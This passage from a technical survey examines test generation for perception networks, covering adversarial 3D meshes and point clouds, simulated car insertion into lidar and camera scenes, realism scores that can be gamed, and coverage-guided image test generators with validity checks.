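At least four fifths of the older attacks' errors disappeared. The comparison slightly favours Mesh Attack because it already has a surface and can skip the fitting step, which itself introduces errors. Even so, a developer who had collected the older attacks' errors would have found few that a physical object could reproduce.

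Mesh Attack starts from a mesh and moves its corners, leaving the list of triangles unchanged. It then picks points on the altered triangles. For a triangle with corners v₁, v₂ and v₃, every point on it has the form

p = λ₁v₁ + λ₂v₂ + λ₃v₃

where the three weights are at least zero and add up to 1. Suppose a point has weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the attack raises the third corner by 0.1, the point rises by 0.02. Because the link is this simple, the program can calculate how each corner affects the classifier's answer and move the corners in the direction that favours the wrong label. All the points it passes to the classifier lie on the altered surface by construction.

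The surface itself can still be unrealistic, so Zhang and colleagues penalise the distance between the old and new points, the distance of each corner from the average of its neighbours, and sharp folds between adjacent triangles. They also cap how far any corner may move. In tests on PointNet, the success rate rose from 5.5% with a cap of 0.02 to 23.8% with a cap of 0.04 and 85.4% with the usual cap of 0.1. Very large caps sent corners flying out of the surface. The lowest caps left objects looking slightly worn, so most of the successes needed more distortion than that.

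The success rate also depended on the seed meshes, falling from 85.4% on closed, manifold meshes to 57.2% on meshes without those properties. Zhang and colleagues also 3D-printed and scanned 15 of the successful objects, and PointNet still misclassified 12 of them. A scan of a real object is strong evidence that a test is physically possible, but it doesn't establish whether the object's original label is still correct.

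Miao, Dong and colleagues, in *Isometric 3D Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2022), show Mesh Attack producing spikes and surfaces that pass through themselves. They add a penalty on changes in Gaussian curvature, which they calculate at each corner as

K = (2π − sum of the triangle angles that meet there) ÷ (area around the corner)

On a flat surface the angles around a point add up to 2π, so the curvature K is zero. Rolling a sheet of paper into a tube leaves K at zero, but pulling a spike out of it changes K. In experiments, the new method succeeded more often than Mesh Attack on all three classifiers (98.5% against 88.1% on PointNet) while changing the curvature much less. About 80% of the objects from its most robust version still fooled PointNet after printing and scanning. However, the curvature penalty alone can't detect a flat tabletop being stretched to twice its length,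 because the curvature is zero before and after.

*Imperceptible 3D Point Cloud Attacks on Lattice-based Barycentric Coordinates* (Tang, Du and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that works without a mesh. It divides the space around an object into small tetrahedra (pyramids with four triangular faces). It describes each point by four weights on the corners of its tetrahedron, just as Mesh Attack describes a point by three weights on the corners of a triangle, and penalises changes in those weights. The method splits the tetrahedra further where the surface is strongly curved or the points are dense. Moving a point by the same distance then changes its weights more, so the penalty limits movement most around fine detail.

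With a standard attack on PointNet, the constraint reduced the distance of the worst stray point from 0.056 to 0.0036, and the attack still always succeeded. An earlier method that maps the whole object onto a sphere had a smaller distance, 0.0021, but changed the curvature more than twice as much. Because a tetrahedron fills a volume, the method limits how far points leave the surface without keeping them on it, although Tang and colleagues present their weights as a way to preserve the surface. In a tetrahedron with equal sides, a move away from the surface counts as much as an equally long move along it. Tang and colleagues did not rebuild the surface or scan a printed object, so their 100% success rate is comparable with the older attacks' rate before rebuilding, and is little evidence of how many of the errors would survive.

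### Placing a car in a recorded street

In road scenes, a generator can add a new object instead of bending an existing one, then check whether the system detects it. In *Multi-sensor Fusion Perception Systems*, Gao, Ma and colleagues (2024) built MultiTest for detectors that combine a laser scanner with a camera and draw a box around every car. Its seeds are pairs of scans and photographs from KITTI, a collection of real drives. The new cars come from 1,674 ShapeNet models that the researchers kept after discarding damaged files and unusual vehicles such as racing cars.

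To add a car to a scan, MultiTest first finds a sensible position and heading for it. It uses a neural network to label the road points, joins them into a surface and picks positions on that surface. A common method fits a flat plane to the scan and treats it as the road, but the plane may include pavements and the strip between two carriageways. After picking a position, MultiTest draws a box around the car and rejects the position if the box overlaps anything in the scan.

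A collision check on scanned points can miss an overlap between a new car and a parked van. The scan shows only the van's near side, so the space inside the van contains no points and can look free. Comparing the new car's box with the labelled boxes of existing objects would catch the overlap, if the van is labelled.

Next, MultiTest simulates a scanner with the same settings as the real one, including its position, its number of beams and the angles between them. It then uses ray casting, following each beam until it first hits the new car and recording a point there. It randomly drops a small share of these points, because real scanners miss weak echoes, and adds a little noise to the rest.

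### The same car at 10 m and at 40 m

A small calculation shows how much depends on the beams. Suppose a scanner 2 m above a flat road has beams 0.2° apart horizontally and 0.4° apart vertically. Treat the back of a car as an upright panel 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m high, facing the scanner. In radians the two angles are about 0.0035 and 0.0070, so at a distance of r metres the beams are about 0.0035r metres apart across the panel and 0.0070r metres apart up it. The expected number of points is

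N ≈ (1.8 ÷ 0.0035r) × (1.5 ÷ 0.0070r)

| | Car at 10 m | Car at 40 m |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between beams, across and up | 3.5 cm and 7 cm | 14 cm and 28 cm |
| Expected points on the car | about 1,100 | about 70 |
| Stretch of road behind it without points | 10 m to 40 m | 40 m to 160 m |

A car four times as far away returns a sixteenth as many lidar points. If a generator moved a car's 1,100 points from 10 m to 40 m without removing any, the resulting car would be 16 times too dense.

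The car also casts a shadow in the scan. The beam that just clears the roof of the nearer car meets the road 40 m from the scanner, so all road points between 10 m and 40 m within the width of the shadow must be removed. The shadow widens with distance, and at 20 m it is 3.6 m wide and reaches 1 m above the road. A pedestrian standing there would have points on the head and shoulders but none on the legs. Points in front of the car stay. If a signpost stands between the scanner and the car, the points on the car behind the post must also be removed.

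Each beam returns at most one point in this simple model, so the tester can easily check the point count. The 1,100 beams that now hit the nearer car used to hit the road or something standing on it, so about 1,100 background points must disappear and the total stays the same. For the car at 40 m, at most about 70 must disappear, since some of the beams that hit it might otherwise have met the road too far away to return an echo.

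Real counts are less regular. In *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector* (Chen and Kuo, 2026), real cars at an intersection in Hannover have 406, 456, 213 and 70 points in successive 10 m bands of distance. The count falls by a factor of 6.5 from the second band to the fourth, close to the 5.4 that the formula predicts for the middles of the bands. The first band doesn't fit at all, probably because each frame combines five scanners and a car far from one may be close to another. A generator for such a site has to cast beams from all five scanners.

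### Keeping the camera and the scanner in agreement

The photograph has to show the same car in the same place. MultiTest converts the car's position from the scanner's coordinates to the camera's, renders the 3D model there with the graphics program Blender, and uses another network to match its colours to the scene. The car should cover only objects that are farther from the camera. MultiTest determines which objects are farther by comparing the distances from the camera to their centres, which can give the wrong order for long vehicles. If a bus's centre is 20 m away and its rear is 14 m away, MultiTest would paint a car inserted at 16 m over the rear of the bus, even where the bus should hide it.

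An inserted car may also hide so much of an existing one that the detector can't be expected to find it. After each insertion, MultiTest estimates how much of each existing object is hidden. If more than 90% of an object is hidden, it marks the object "DontCare" and ignores the detector's output for it. Otherwise the test would report a missed car that neither sensor could pick up.

A percentage is a crude limit because it ignores how many points remain. A car that is 85% hidden still has about 165 points at 10 m in the example above, but only about 10 at 40 m. Real data have the same problem. Chen and Kuo found that 21% of the labelled cars in one set of real frames from the Hannover site contained no points after the frames had been cropped and thinned. A test generator should probably also require a minimum number of visible points.

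Gao and colleagues measured the effect of these steps by replacing some of them with simpler ones. In the table, the image and scan distances compare a trained network's activations on generated and real data, so lower is better. Consistency is the overlap between the car's box in the photograph and its box from the scan, projected into the photograph. A value of 1 is a perfect match.

| Method | Image distance | Scan distance | Consistency |
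|---|---|---|---|
| Copied car, random position | 106.1 | 148.2 | 0.31 |
| Copied car, position on the road | 107.6 | 115.6 | 0.30 |
| Simulated car, random position | 91.3 | 111.1 | 0.83 |
| Two single-sensor tools together | 65.6 | 133.6 | 0.01 |
| MultiTest | 86.9 | 88.9 | 0.82 |

The pair of single-sensor tools has the best image score but almost no agreement between its sensors, so its photographs typically show a car where the scan has none. Gao and colleagues attribute the better image score to the pair's inserting one car per photograph, while MultiTest may insert three. When MultiTest inserted a single car, its distance fell to 62.5.

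The consistency score doesn't detect badly placed cars, because both sensors can agree perfectly about a car parked across a pavement. Simulated cars in random positions scored 0.83, marginally better than MultiTest. The scan distance does improve by about a fifth with sensible positions. Sixteen people, seven of them with more than two years' experience in autonomous driving, also ranked the four versions for 20 scenes. They preferred MultiTest for the photograph, the scan and the agreement between them.

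### Counting the detectors' failures

MultiTest needs no new labels to check the detector's output. The detector should find everything it found in the seed scene, plus the inserted car, whose box is already known. To look for harder scenes, MultiTest keeps an insertion only if it raises an error score based on missed objects, false detections and badly placed boxes, with more weight on errors near the vehicle.

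Gao and colleagues ran this search on 200 seeds with three combined detectors and two that used a single sensor. They measured average precision, a score out of 100 that rises when a detector finds more of the real objects and reports fewer that aren't there. For 3D boxes, average precision fell by an average of 22.8 points on MultiTest's scenes, compared with 8.9 for random insertions and 3.1 for the two single-sensor tools together. On average, a detector missed 108 objects in the guided tests and 72 in the random ones.

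The differences are large, but the researchers don't report how many of the failures are false alarms, and a guided search tends to collect false alarms. Suppose 2% of the generated scenes contain a badly rendered car, and a detector fails on half of those scenes and on 5% of the sound ones. Flawed scenes would then cause about one failure in six. Checking a random sample of all generated scenes would miss this, so the tester should also check a sample of the failures.

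Retraining provides some further evidence. After the detectors trained on a fifth of the generated scenes, their average precision on the rest rose from 69.1 to 86.2. However, the same generator made both sets, so part of the gain may come from learning what ShapeNet cars look like in MultiTest's rendering. A gain on real scenes with difficult traffic would be stronger evidence.

Inserting several cars is also harder than inserting one. With the detector EPNet and up to ten tries per car, 70% of the seeds yielded a suitable scene with one new car, but only 28% with three. Busy streets have few free places for new cars, so the tests are biased towards emptier roads.

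### Several vehicles and a tolerant check

Some systems let vehicles share their scans, so that one can warn another about a pedestrian behind a lorry. Testing such a system requires a scan from every vehicle, and the scans must be consistent with one another. *Generate Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* (Guo, Gao and colleagues, 2025) presents V2XGen, a tool that generates such tests (V2X stands for "vehicle to everything"). To add an object, V2XGen chooses a position in shared world coordinates, converts it to each vehicle's own coordinates and keeps it only if it is on the road and free of collisions in every view. The object must also be less than 90% hidden from at least one cooperating vehicle, so that the test doesn't require the vehicles to detect something none of them can see.

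V2XGen then casts rays separately for each vehicle. If the new car hides part of the street from one vehicle, the tool removes the hidden background points from that vehicle's scan. If a van partly hides the new car from another vehicle, the tool removes the car's hidden points from that scan.

V2XGen can also delete a car, which is harder because removing the car's points leaves an empty shadow with no object to cause it. The tool fills in the road with simulated points, and if the shadow covers part of another labelled object, it replaces that object with a 3D model of the same size. The result is plausible but still a guess, because the vehicles' scans may not contain enough points to restore an unlabelled object, such as a bollard, that stood behind the car. The tool's other changes combine deletion and insertion, and are kept small so that they stay believable. For example, it turns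 a car by 5° to 30° and changes its dimensions by at most 10%.

The baseline for V2XGen was a set of tools made for single vehicles, with the same conversion between viewpoints added. V2XGen's scans were closer to real ones than the baseline's by 5.2% after one change, 8.6% after two and 12.5% after three. The gap widens because unfilled shadows and impossible points accumulate in the baseline's scans.

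A detector's boxes move slightly whenever the input changes, so requiring exactly the same boxes as before would produce many false alarms. V2XGen follows earlier work in using a softer comparison based on average precision, which accepts a box if its overlap with the correct one is large enough. The overlap is the area that the two boxes share, divided by the area that they cover together, and the threshold is 0.5. For two boxes of length L, one of them shifted lengthwise by d,

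overlap = (L − d) ÷ (L + d)

A shift of 10 cm on a 4 m car gives an overlap of 0.95, which passes. The overlap stays above 0.5 until the shift reaches a third of the car's length, so a box that is 1.3 m out of place also passes. This threshold removes trivial alarms, but it can also hide an error as large as the gap between two queuing cars. A tester who cares about parking or close following needs a stricter threshold and will have to look at more borderline cases.

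### Realism scores that ignore objects

Most of these studies use a distance between generated and real scans as evidence of realism. November 2026 reports from the UrbanTwin challenge show that some distances are weak evidence. Teams receive a digital twin, a simulated copy of a real intersection, and train detectors on it for use on real scans. They also submit 50 synthetic frames. The organisers pool these frames, sample 10,000 points and compare them with points from hidden real frames using four distance measures. The average of the four makes up 40% of a team's score.

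One of the four is the Fréchet point-cloud distance. In its original form, as Triess, Rist and colleagues (2022), in *A Realism Metric for Generated LiDAR Point Clouds*, explain, it compares features that a trained network extracts from single objects. Upganlawar (2026), in *Geometric Refinement and Distributional Alignment for Sim2Real Roadside LiDAR Detection*, read the competition's code and found that its version uses only the mean μ and the covariance Σ of the raw coordinates. The squared form of such a distance between real points (r) and generated points (g) is

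|μᵣ − μ₉|² + trace(Σᵣ + Σ₉ − 2(ΣᵣΣ₉)^½)

with the subscript 9 standing for g. The mean has three numbers and the covariance six, so nine numbers describe each cloud completely as far as this measure is concerned. A shapeless haze with the right centre, spread and tilt would score as well as a perfect copy of the street.

Upganlawar used this knowledge to shift and stretch the synthetic points along each axis, bringing their centre and spread closer to those of real frames. The correction was probably genuine, because the twin had been about 20% too compressed in height and the other three measures improved or held steady. A later experiment is more troubling, because matching the full distribution of values along each axis improved two of the measures but nearly doubled the nine-number distance and slightly lowered the overall score.

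Chen and Kuo went further in a later edition of the challenge, whose Hannover track they won. They divided the space into columns 1 m square, each with 25 layers, and measured the share of real points in each cell. They then gave each cell of a synthetic frame the same share, using the twin's points where there were enough and making up any shortfall with points placed at random inside the cell. Only about 29% of the submitted points came from the simulation. The frames scored 0.947 for realism, against 0.589 for the unmodified twin and 0.949 for real frames compared with other real frames.

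No scanner could have returned such frames, because points at random positions in a cell fill its volume instead of lying on a surface. The problem is worst for traffic, since the target for each cell is an average over many frames. If a car occupies a cell in one frame out of ten, the recipe puts about a tenth of the car's points there in every frame, and the lane fills with sparse, scattered points. Chen and Kuo acknowledge that such scores "say little about object fidelity".

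They trained their detectors on data with corrected simulated cars rather than on these frames. The original simulated cars were too small and had about half as many points as real ones. Correcting them raised the average precision of single detectors for real cars from about 0.56 to 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1. Realistic objects helped the detectors, even though the realism score could approach its maximum without them.

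Triess and colleagues trained a network to distinguish real, simulated and distorted scans. It gives a separate score to each of 256 neighbourhoods in a scan. In their examples, these scores identify simulated cars next to real ones, a difference that a score pooled over the whole scan would average out. This could help a tester find badly inserted objects, but it depends on what the network learned to classify as distorted.

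Even a better score wouldn't show that a test gives the right verdict. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of differences between simulated and real driving tests. It warns that an inaccurate simulation can report failures that never occur on the road and miss ones that do. Only 61 of the studies combined different kinds of measurement, such as sensor data and driving behaviour. The direct approach is to repeat some of the tests with a real object and compare the verdicts, as Miao and colleagues did on a small scale with their printed models.

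### Points at the origin

Strict rules can also make tests less realistic. On the challenge's other track, which uses an intersection in Los Angeles, the synthetic frames scored badly on one of the four distance measures however the points were rearranged. Upganlawar (2026), in *Coordinate Frame Recovery, Per Class NMS and Null Return Modelling*, traced the problem to the file format. The dataset stores missing returns, beams whose echo never came back, as points with the coordinates (0, 0, 0). These made up about 31% of the points in the real frames, varying only between 30.4% and 32.1%, but the twin had none.

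Frames in this dataset contain thousands of identical points at the centre of the scanner, recorded as zeros. Removing them from generated frames would give the detector a kind of input that the dataset never contains, although almost any geometric check would delete them as degenerate because no surface can be there. Adding zeros to the synthetic frames, together with a vertical correction and a better choice of frames, raised the realism score from 0.880 to 0.922. The score was highest with 23% zeros, well below the true share, because the remaining points still differed from real ones, so tuning the generator to the score alone would have produced the wrong rate.

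Upganlawar cautions that the zeros are a convention of this sensor's output in this dataset, not of laser scanners in general. A tester first has to look at the real files and the software between the scanner and the network. If that software discards the zeros on loading, it makes no difference whether the generator keeps them.

If the zeros reach the network, each mutation has to handle them separately. Suppose a frame has 60,000 entries, 18,600 of them zeros, and a mutation moves the whole scene 1 m to the left. If it moves the zeros too, it creates a dense clump of 18,600 points next to the scanner, and the detector may well report an obstacle. When a mutation inserts a car, however, some zeros have to change. If a beam that had returned nothing now hits the car, its zero has to become a point on the car, and if the generator simulates a lost echo, that point has to become a zero.

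## Images outside the training data and inflated coverage

A mutation has much less structure to break in an image than in a mesh or a laser scan. Any grid of whole numbers from 0 to 255 is a legal greyscale picture, so every altered image loads, but it may no longer resemble anything the network should be able to handle. The first generators for neural networks were designed to prevent this by limiting how the pixels could change. Dola and colleagues later measured how well this worked for three of them.

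### Three generators that search for inactive neurons

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, introduced neuron coverage together with a generator that raises it. DeepXplore needs several networks that perform the same task and a seed that they all classify alike. It picks one network j at random and one neuron n that no test has activated yet. It then looks for an image x that maximises

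ΣFᵢ(x) − λ₁Fⱼ(x) + λ₂fₙ(x)

Fᵢ(x) is the probability that network i assigns to the seed's class, and the sum covers every network except j. The first two terms together increase when network j moves away from the seed's class while the others still predict it. The last term is the output of neuron n, and the weights λ₁ and λ₂ balance the terms. DeepXplore calculates the gradient of this expression, which gives the effect of a small change in each pixel. It shifts the pixels slightly in the direction that most increases the expression, recalculates the gradient, and repeats until the networks disagree.

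Disagreement between networks can reveal an error without a label. If one network classifies an image as "car" and another as "face", at least one is wrong, provided the image has a correct answer. Training pushes the networks to agree only on images like those in the training data, so a search for disagreement can easily produce images unlike that data.

Pei and colleagues restricted each step in one of three ways to keep the tests "valid and realistic". The light constraint brightens or darkens every pixel by the same amount. The occlusion constraint allows changes only inside one small rectangle, and the blackout constraint darkens several tiny patches, like dirt on a lens. In one example, a driving network steers correctly on a photograph of a bend but turns into the guard rail on a slightly darker copy.

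*DLFuzz* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) removed the need for several networks by comparing one network's answers before and after the mutation. DLFuzz raises the scores of the four runner-up classes and the outputs of ten chosen neurons. It keeps mutating an image only if the image has raised coverage and is still very close to its seed. On LeNet-1, the average distance from the seed was 0.28, compared with 8.26 for DeepXplore. The researchers looked at all 366 of DLFuzz's failures and found none in which the mutation had changed the object's identity.

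*Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2018) presents DeepConcolic, a tool that uses algebra to activate one neuron at a time. "Concolic" combines "concrete", for running the network on actual images, with "symbolic", for solving equations about it. The tool first finds the existing test that comes closest to activating the chosen neuron, then calculates a nearby image that does activate it. A typical neuron outputs zero unless a weighted sum u of its inputs is positive. As long as the neurons in earlier layers stay on or off as they were, u is a linear function of the pixels, so a solver can find the smallest change to the image that makes u positive.

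A neuron with two input pixels might compute u = 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.5 and switch on when u is above 0. With pixel values of 0.2 and 0.3, u is −0.4. Raising x₁ and lowering x₂ by the same amount d adds 3d to u, so the neuron switches on once d exceeds about 0.133. This calculation doesn't depend on what the image shows. DeepConcolic's only validity check is whether the new image lies within a set distance of a labelled one. When collecting failures, Sun and colleagues allowed every pixel to change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, or up to 100 pixels (out of 784 in a handwritten digit) to change by any amount. Starting from a single digit, DeepConcolic activated up to 97.6% of a network's neurons, while DeepXplore activated between 81% and 83%.

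### A validator trained on the same data

Dola and colleagues built a validator from a variational autoencoder to find out how many of these tests resemble the training data. The autoencoder's first network, the encoder, maps an image to a range of likely positions in a latent space, where each position is a much shorter list of numbers than the image's pixels. The second, the decoder, takes one position from that range and returns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each pixel of a reconstructed image. Both networks are trained on the classifier's training images, so they reconstruct similar images well. The validator's score, the reconstruction probability, measures how likely the original image is given these means and standard deviations.

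If those expectations take the form of normal distributions, a pixel with the value x lowers the logarithm of the score by

(x − μ)² ÷ 2σ²

If σ is 0.1 for every pixel in a 784-pixel image of a digit, a stray pixel of 0.9 where the decoder predicts 0.1 lowers the score by 32. Shifting every pixel by 0.05 from its predicted value lowers the score by 0.125 per pixel, or 98 in total, about as much as three stray pixels. A faint change across the whole image can therefore lower the score sharply.

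The validator also needs a threshold below which it rejects an image. Dola and colleagues chose it with a second dataset that stood for invalid inputs. The images had to have the same dimensions as the valid ones but show entirely different things. For the handwritten digits of the MNIST collection they used pictures of clothing, and for SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, they used the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10. They scored both kinds of image, tried a range of thresholds and kept the one with the highest F-measure:

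F = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

P is the share of rejected images that were foreign, and R is the share of foreign images that the validator rejected. Repeating the procedure with PixelCNN++, a different kind of generative model that predicts an image pixel by pixel, produced low error rates.

| Validator | Digits rejected | Clothing accepted | House numbers rejected | CIFAR-10 images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
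| Autoencoder | 0.3% | 1.42% | 2.4% | 6.19% |
| PixelCNN++ | 0.14% | 0.56% | 2% | 10.66% |

However, separating digits from clothing is much easier than judging a slightly damaged digit. Suppose nearly all digits score above −100 and nearly all clothing scores below −900. Every threshold between those scores then has almost the same F-measure, but a damaged digit that scores −500 is valid with a threshold of −700 and invalid with one of −300. The error rates in the table are therefore weak evidence of how well a validator judges borderline inputs, which make up most generated tests.

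### How many tests the validator rejected

The experiment covered four digit classifiers and four house-number classifiers, with between 52 and 28,884 neurons each. DeepXplore and DLFuzz started from 500 seeds per dataset. DeepConcolic started from one seed and had 12 hours. On average, the autoencoder judged 42% of the tests invalid, but the share varied enormously. These are the results for digits:

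| Generator | Rejected by the autoencoder | Rejected by PixelCNN++ |
|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore, light | 94% and 63% on two networks, under 1% on the others | a high share |
| DeepXplore, occlusion | over 90% | a high share |
| DeepXplore, blackout | under 1% | none |
| DLFuzz | 36% to 46% on three networks, under 1% on the fourth | all |
| DeepConcolic | all | all |

For house numbers, the autoencoder rejected 9% to 20% of DLFuzz's tests and again all of DeepConcolic's.

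The results for the light constraint suggest that a test can count as "invalid" even when its digit is recognisable. Brightening every pixel turns the black background of a digit grey. A person can still read the digit and a camera could record it, but the training images have black backgrounds, so the score falls. Blackout can only darken pixels, and the background is already black, so its patches change only the strokes, which probably explains why nearly all of these tests passed. Yet enough patches on the left side of an 8 can leave a 3, which the validator would accept as a typical digit. The validator learned from images without labels, so it cannot detect whether a mutation has preserved the seed's label.

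The two validators' results differed most for DLFuzz. On the fourth digit network, the autoencoder rejected under 1% of DLFuzz's tests and PixelCNN++ rejected all of them, although both validators had an F-measure of 0.99 on digits and clothing. DLFuzz's designers had found nothing wrong with any of their 366 images, and Riccio and Tonella later found cases in which human judgments differed from the autoencoder's results. The 42% figure is therefore best read as the share of tests that one particular model classified as unlike its training data. DeepConcolic's result is firmer because both models rejected every test it produced.

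### Coverage from invalid tests

Dola and colleagues then compared the coverage of the valid and invalid tests. Besides neuron coverage, they used three finer measures. One divides each neuron's range of outputs on the training data into 100 sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. The other two count how often tests push neurons outside that range, which atypical images should be especially likely to do. On the digit network LeNet-5, DeepXplore's valid tests pushed 0.4% of the neurons above their maximum on the training data, while its invalid tests pushed 6.7% above it.

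Across eight networks, three generators and four measures, the invalid tests achieved at least as much coverage as the valid ones in 72% of the comparisons. This figure overstates the problem because a third of the comparisons involve DeepConcolic, which produced no valid tests, so its invalid tests necessarily achieved at least as much coverage. Without DeepConcolic, the published tables show the same result in 38 of 64 comparisons (59%), including nine ties. Most of these 38 come from DeepXplore (27 of its 32 comparisons), and the rest come from DLFuzz (11 of 32).

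The sets also differ in size, and more tests usually activate more neurons. A smaller comparison on LeNet-1 avoids this problem by using the first 100 valid and the first 100 invalid tests from DeepXplore. The valid tests activated 36 of the 52 neurons (0.692 coverage), and the invalid tests activated 35 (0.673). The two sets had 29 activated neurons in common, so together they activated 42 (0.808), including six that were activated only by images the validator had rejected.

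The right control would be another 100 valid tests, which might also have activated some of those six neurons. The effect also depends on the generator. With DLFuzz, the valid tests activated 24 neurons and the invalid tests activated 23 of the same neurons, so coverage stayed at 0.462.

Still, the DeepXplore case shows a problem with using coverage as a target. If a team requires 80% coverage before releasing a network, the 100 valid tests fall well short, but adding 100 unusable images meets the requirement without testing the network on any more valid inputs. In an ordinary program, most of the extra coverage would be in the error-handling code, where the team could spot it. A network has no separate error-handling code, so the team cannot tell from the coverage figure which images activated a neuron.

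A generator that maximises coverage makes this worse. Once valid images have activated the neurons that are easiest to activate, the rest may respond only to strange combinations of pixels, and the gradient steers the generator straight towards those combinations. Dola and colleagues suggest restoring the missing separation by putting a validator in front of the deployed network. Developers could then test the network on images the validator accepts, and test the validator itself on a wider range of images.

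### Adding validity to the search

The simplest way to use a validator is to run the old generator and discard whatever the validator rejects. Dola and colleagues instead added the reconstruction probability p(x) to the quantity that the generator maximises:

objective = (DeepXplore's objective) + λ·p(x)

At each step, the program encodes the current image, samples a point from the latent space, decodes it and calculates p(x). It then computes the gradient of the full objective, applies the light, occlusion or blackout constraint, and changes the pixels. If the networks disagree and p(x) is above the threshold, it saves the image and moves on to the next seed. Otherwise it continues for up to 30 steps. The added term moves the image closer to the training data, while the other terms change it to make the networks disagree and to activate inactive neurons.

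The baseline ran DeepXplore and then discarded invalid tests using the same validator, so the comparison measured the benefit of guiding the search instead of filtering its output. From 200 seeds per dataset, the guided search produced 5.6 times as many valid tests for digits and 1.6 times as many for house numbers. The average time per valid test fell from 4.7 to 1.7 minutes. Neuron coverage from valid tests was at least as high as DeepXplore's on all eight networks. The results for individual networks give slightly different totals.

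| Network | Valid tests, discarding | Valid tests, guided | Minutes per valid test, discarding | Minutes per valid test, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, LeNet-1 | 1 | 29 | 103.8 | 3.3 |
| Digits, LeNet-4 | 3 | 54 | 34.3 | 1.4 |
| Digits, LeNet-5 | 3 | 56 | 32.2 | 1.1 |
| Digits, fourth network | 29 | 52 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| House numbers, ALL-CNN-A | 12 | 17 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| House numbers, ALL-CNN-B | 9 | 20 | 7.4 | 4.9 |
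| House numbers, ALL-CNN-C | 11 | 21 | 6.3 | 4.3 |
| House numbers, VGG19 | 53 | 83 | 2.5 | 1.7 |

Guidance helped most on the three LeNet networks, where discarding invalid tests left almost none. On the other networks it increased the number of valid tests by 40% to 120%, though on ALL-CNN-A each valid test took slightly longer to generate than without guidance. Each guided step takes longer because it includes a pass through the autoencoder, so the method saves time only if it avoids enough wasted steps. The 1.7 minutes presumably excludes the time the researchers spent trying different values of λ to find the best one.

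A more basic limit is that the autoencoder both defines validity and scores the result. The guided search saves only tests that the autoencoder rates as valid, so every saved test counts as valid. The search uses gradient ascent, which is good at finding images that a classifier gets wrong and could also find odd images that the autoencoder overrates. PixelCNN++ or human judges could have provided an independent check, but Dola and colleagues used PixelCNN++ only on the three older generators.

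Generative models can also fail on ordinary images from outside the training data. A variational autoencoder trained on CIFAR-10 can assign a higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10's own photographs. No threshold could then reject the house numbers without also rejecting many valid images. Dola and colleagues chose MNIST and SVHN because models trained on them do not have this problem. Their error rates therefore don't show how the method would perform on varied photographs, and a developer would have to repeat the check with several outside datasets before using it on such photographs.

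Finally, the validator gives higher scores to inputs that resemble common training data, whereas testers often look for rare situations that this data lacks. An unusual but readable handwriting style may score as low as a damaged digit, so lowering the threshold to accept more unusual styles also admits more damaged digits.

### Does coverage follow real faults?

Even when all test inputs are valid, coverage is a good target only if higher coverage means finding more faults. Natural images are all valid, but coverage does not correlate significantly with errors on them, which is evidence against using it as a target. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) cites studies in which the correlation became positive once the sets contained adversarial images, which are altered to fool a network. This would be expected if coverage mainly reflects whether an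 image is unusual.

*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) repeated an earlier comparison on a larger model and found coverage-driven generation less effective than methods that follow the gradient towards a wrong answer. However, retraining with gradient-based methods could not repair the defects that the coverage-driven search had found, so the two searches probably expose different weaknesses.

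In the survey by Guo and colleagues, 36 studies of coverage-guided generators counted failures, but only eight tested whether the guidance had any effect. A generator can produce many failures because its mutations are harsh, regardless of its coverage measure. In *FuzzInsight*, Vekariya and colleagues used seven measures to guide the search and found that retraining on the failures each search found improved robustness by broadly similar amounts, although the slowest measure took about 25 times as long as the fastest.

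Newer measures don't simply count active neurons, but they may be just as sensitive to strange images. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) examines one called Neural Coverage, which uses the variance of neurons' outputs and the relations between them. If a neuron's outputs on two tests are 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, so adding tests can reduce coverage. The measure also has no upper limit. Adding two strange images with outputs of 40 and −40 instead would raise the variance from 100 to 850, far more than any number of ordinary images could.

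The measure's designers had offered as evidence that it ranked an ordinary test set above a set of slightly altered images that didn't change the network's answers. Kim and colleagues checked the assumption that the ordinary set was better, using 101 mutants, which are copies of a network with artificial faults that imitate developers' mistakes. The ordinary images exposed 44 of the mutants and the altered ones exposed 46. The difference is small, but it shows that the assumed ranking doesn't always hold.

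Vekariya, Golagha and colleagues (2025) report the most favourable recent result in *Latent Space Class Dispersion*. They measure how far test images lie, on average, from the centre of their class in the classifier's last hidden layer. They generated altered images with a fuzzer, reported that a high share of them were valid, and trained 129 mutants. The mutation score reflects how often the mutants' answers differ from the original network's. Their measure had a correlation of 0.87 with this score, compared with 0.25 for an older measure based on how surprising a test is.

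This is encouraging, but the study used the original and fuzzed test sets of only three image collections, so the correlation appears to rest on very few points. Unusual images could also raise both numbers, since they lie far from the class centres and networks tend to disagree about them. A stricter test would compare sets of equal size in which people had confirmed every image, and check whether those with higher coverage exposed more faults. Researchers would probably have to use artificial faults here too because, as Kim and colleagues note, no comprehensive benchmark of real ones exists yet.

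## Images judged by people, and generators that search a learned image space

The validators in Dola and colleagues' experiment measured how closely an image resembled the training data, which is only an indirect measure of whether a person can read it. Riccio and Tonella measured readability directly by recruiting 220 people through a crowdsourcing website to label images from five test generators. They also applied two automatic validators to the same images. The validators were much worse at spotting unreadable images than their overall score suggests. Many of the images that people could read no longer showed what their seeds had shown.

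### Pixels, latent codes and curves

The five generators change images in three ways. DeepXplore and DLFuzz alter pixels directly. Their images stay close to the seeds, so they add little new to the original dataset.

Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2020), in *SINVAD*, search a latent space instead. The encoder E of a variational autoencoder converts a digit into a list of 400 numbers, the search changes these numbers, and the decoder D draws the result. The decoder has only learned to draw digits, so its output usually looks like one. Blending two digits x₀ and x₁ in equal parts shows the difference:

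pixel blend = ½x₀ + ½x₁

latent blend = D(½E(x₀) + ½E(x₁))

The pixel blend shows both digits overlaid at half strength, while the latent blend is usually a single digit with an intermediate shape.

Starting from a seed x₀, Sinvad looks for an image x that minimises
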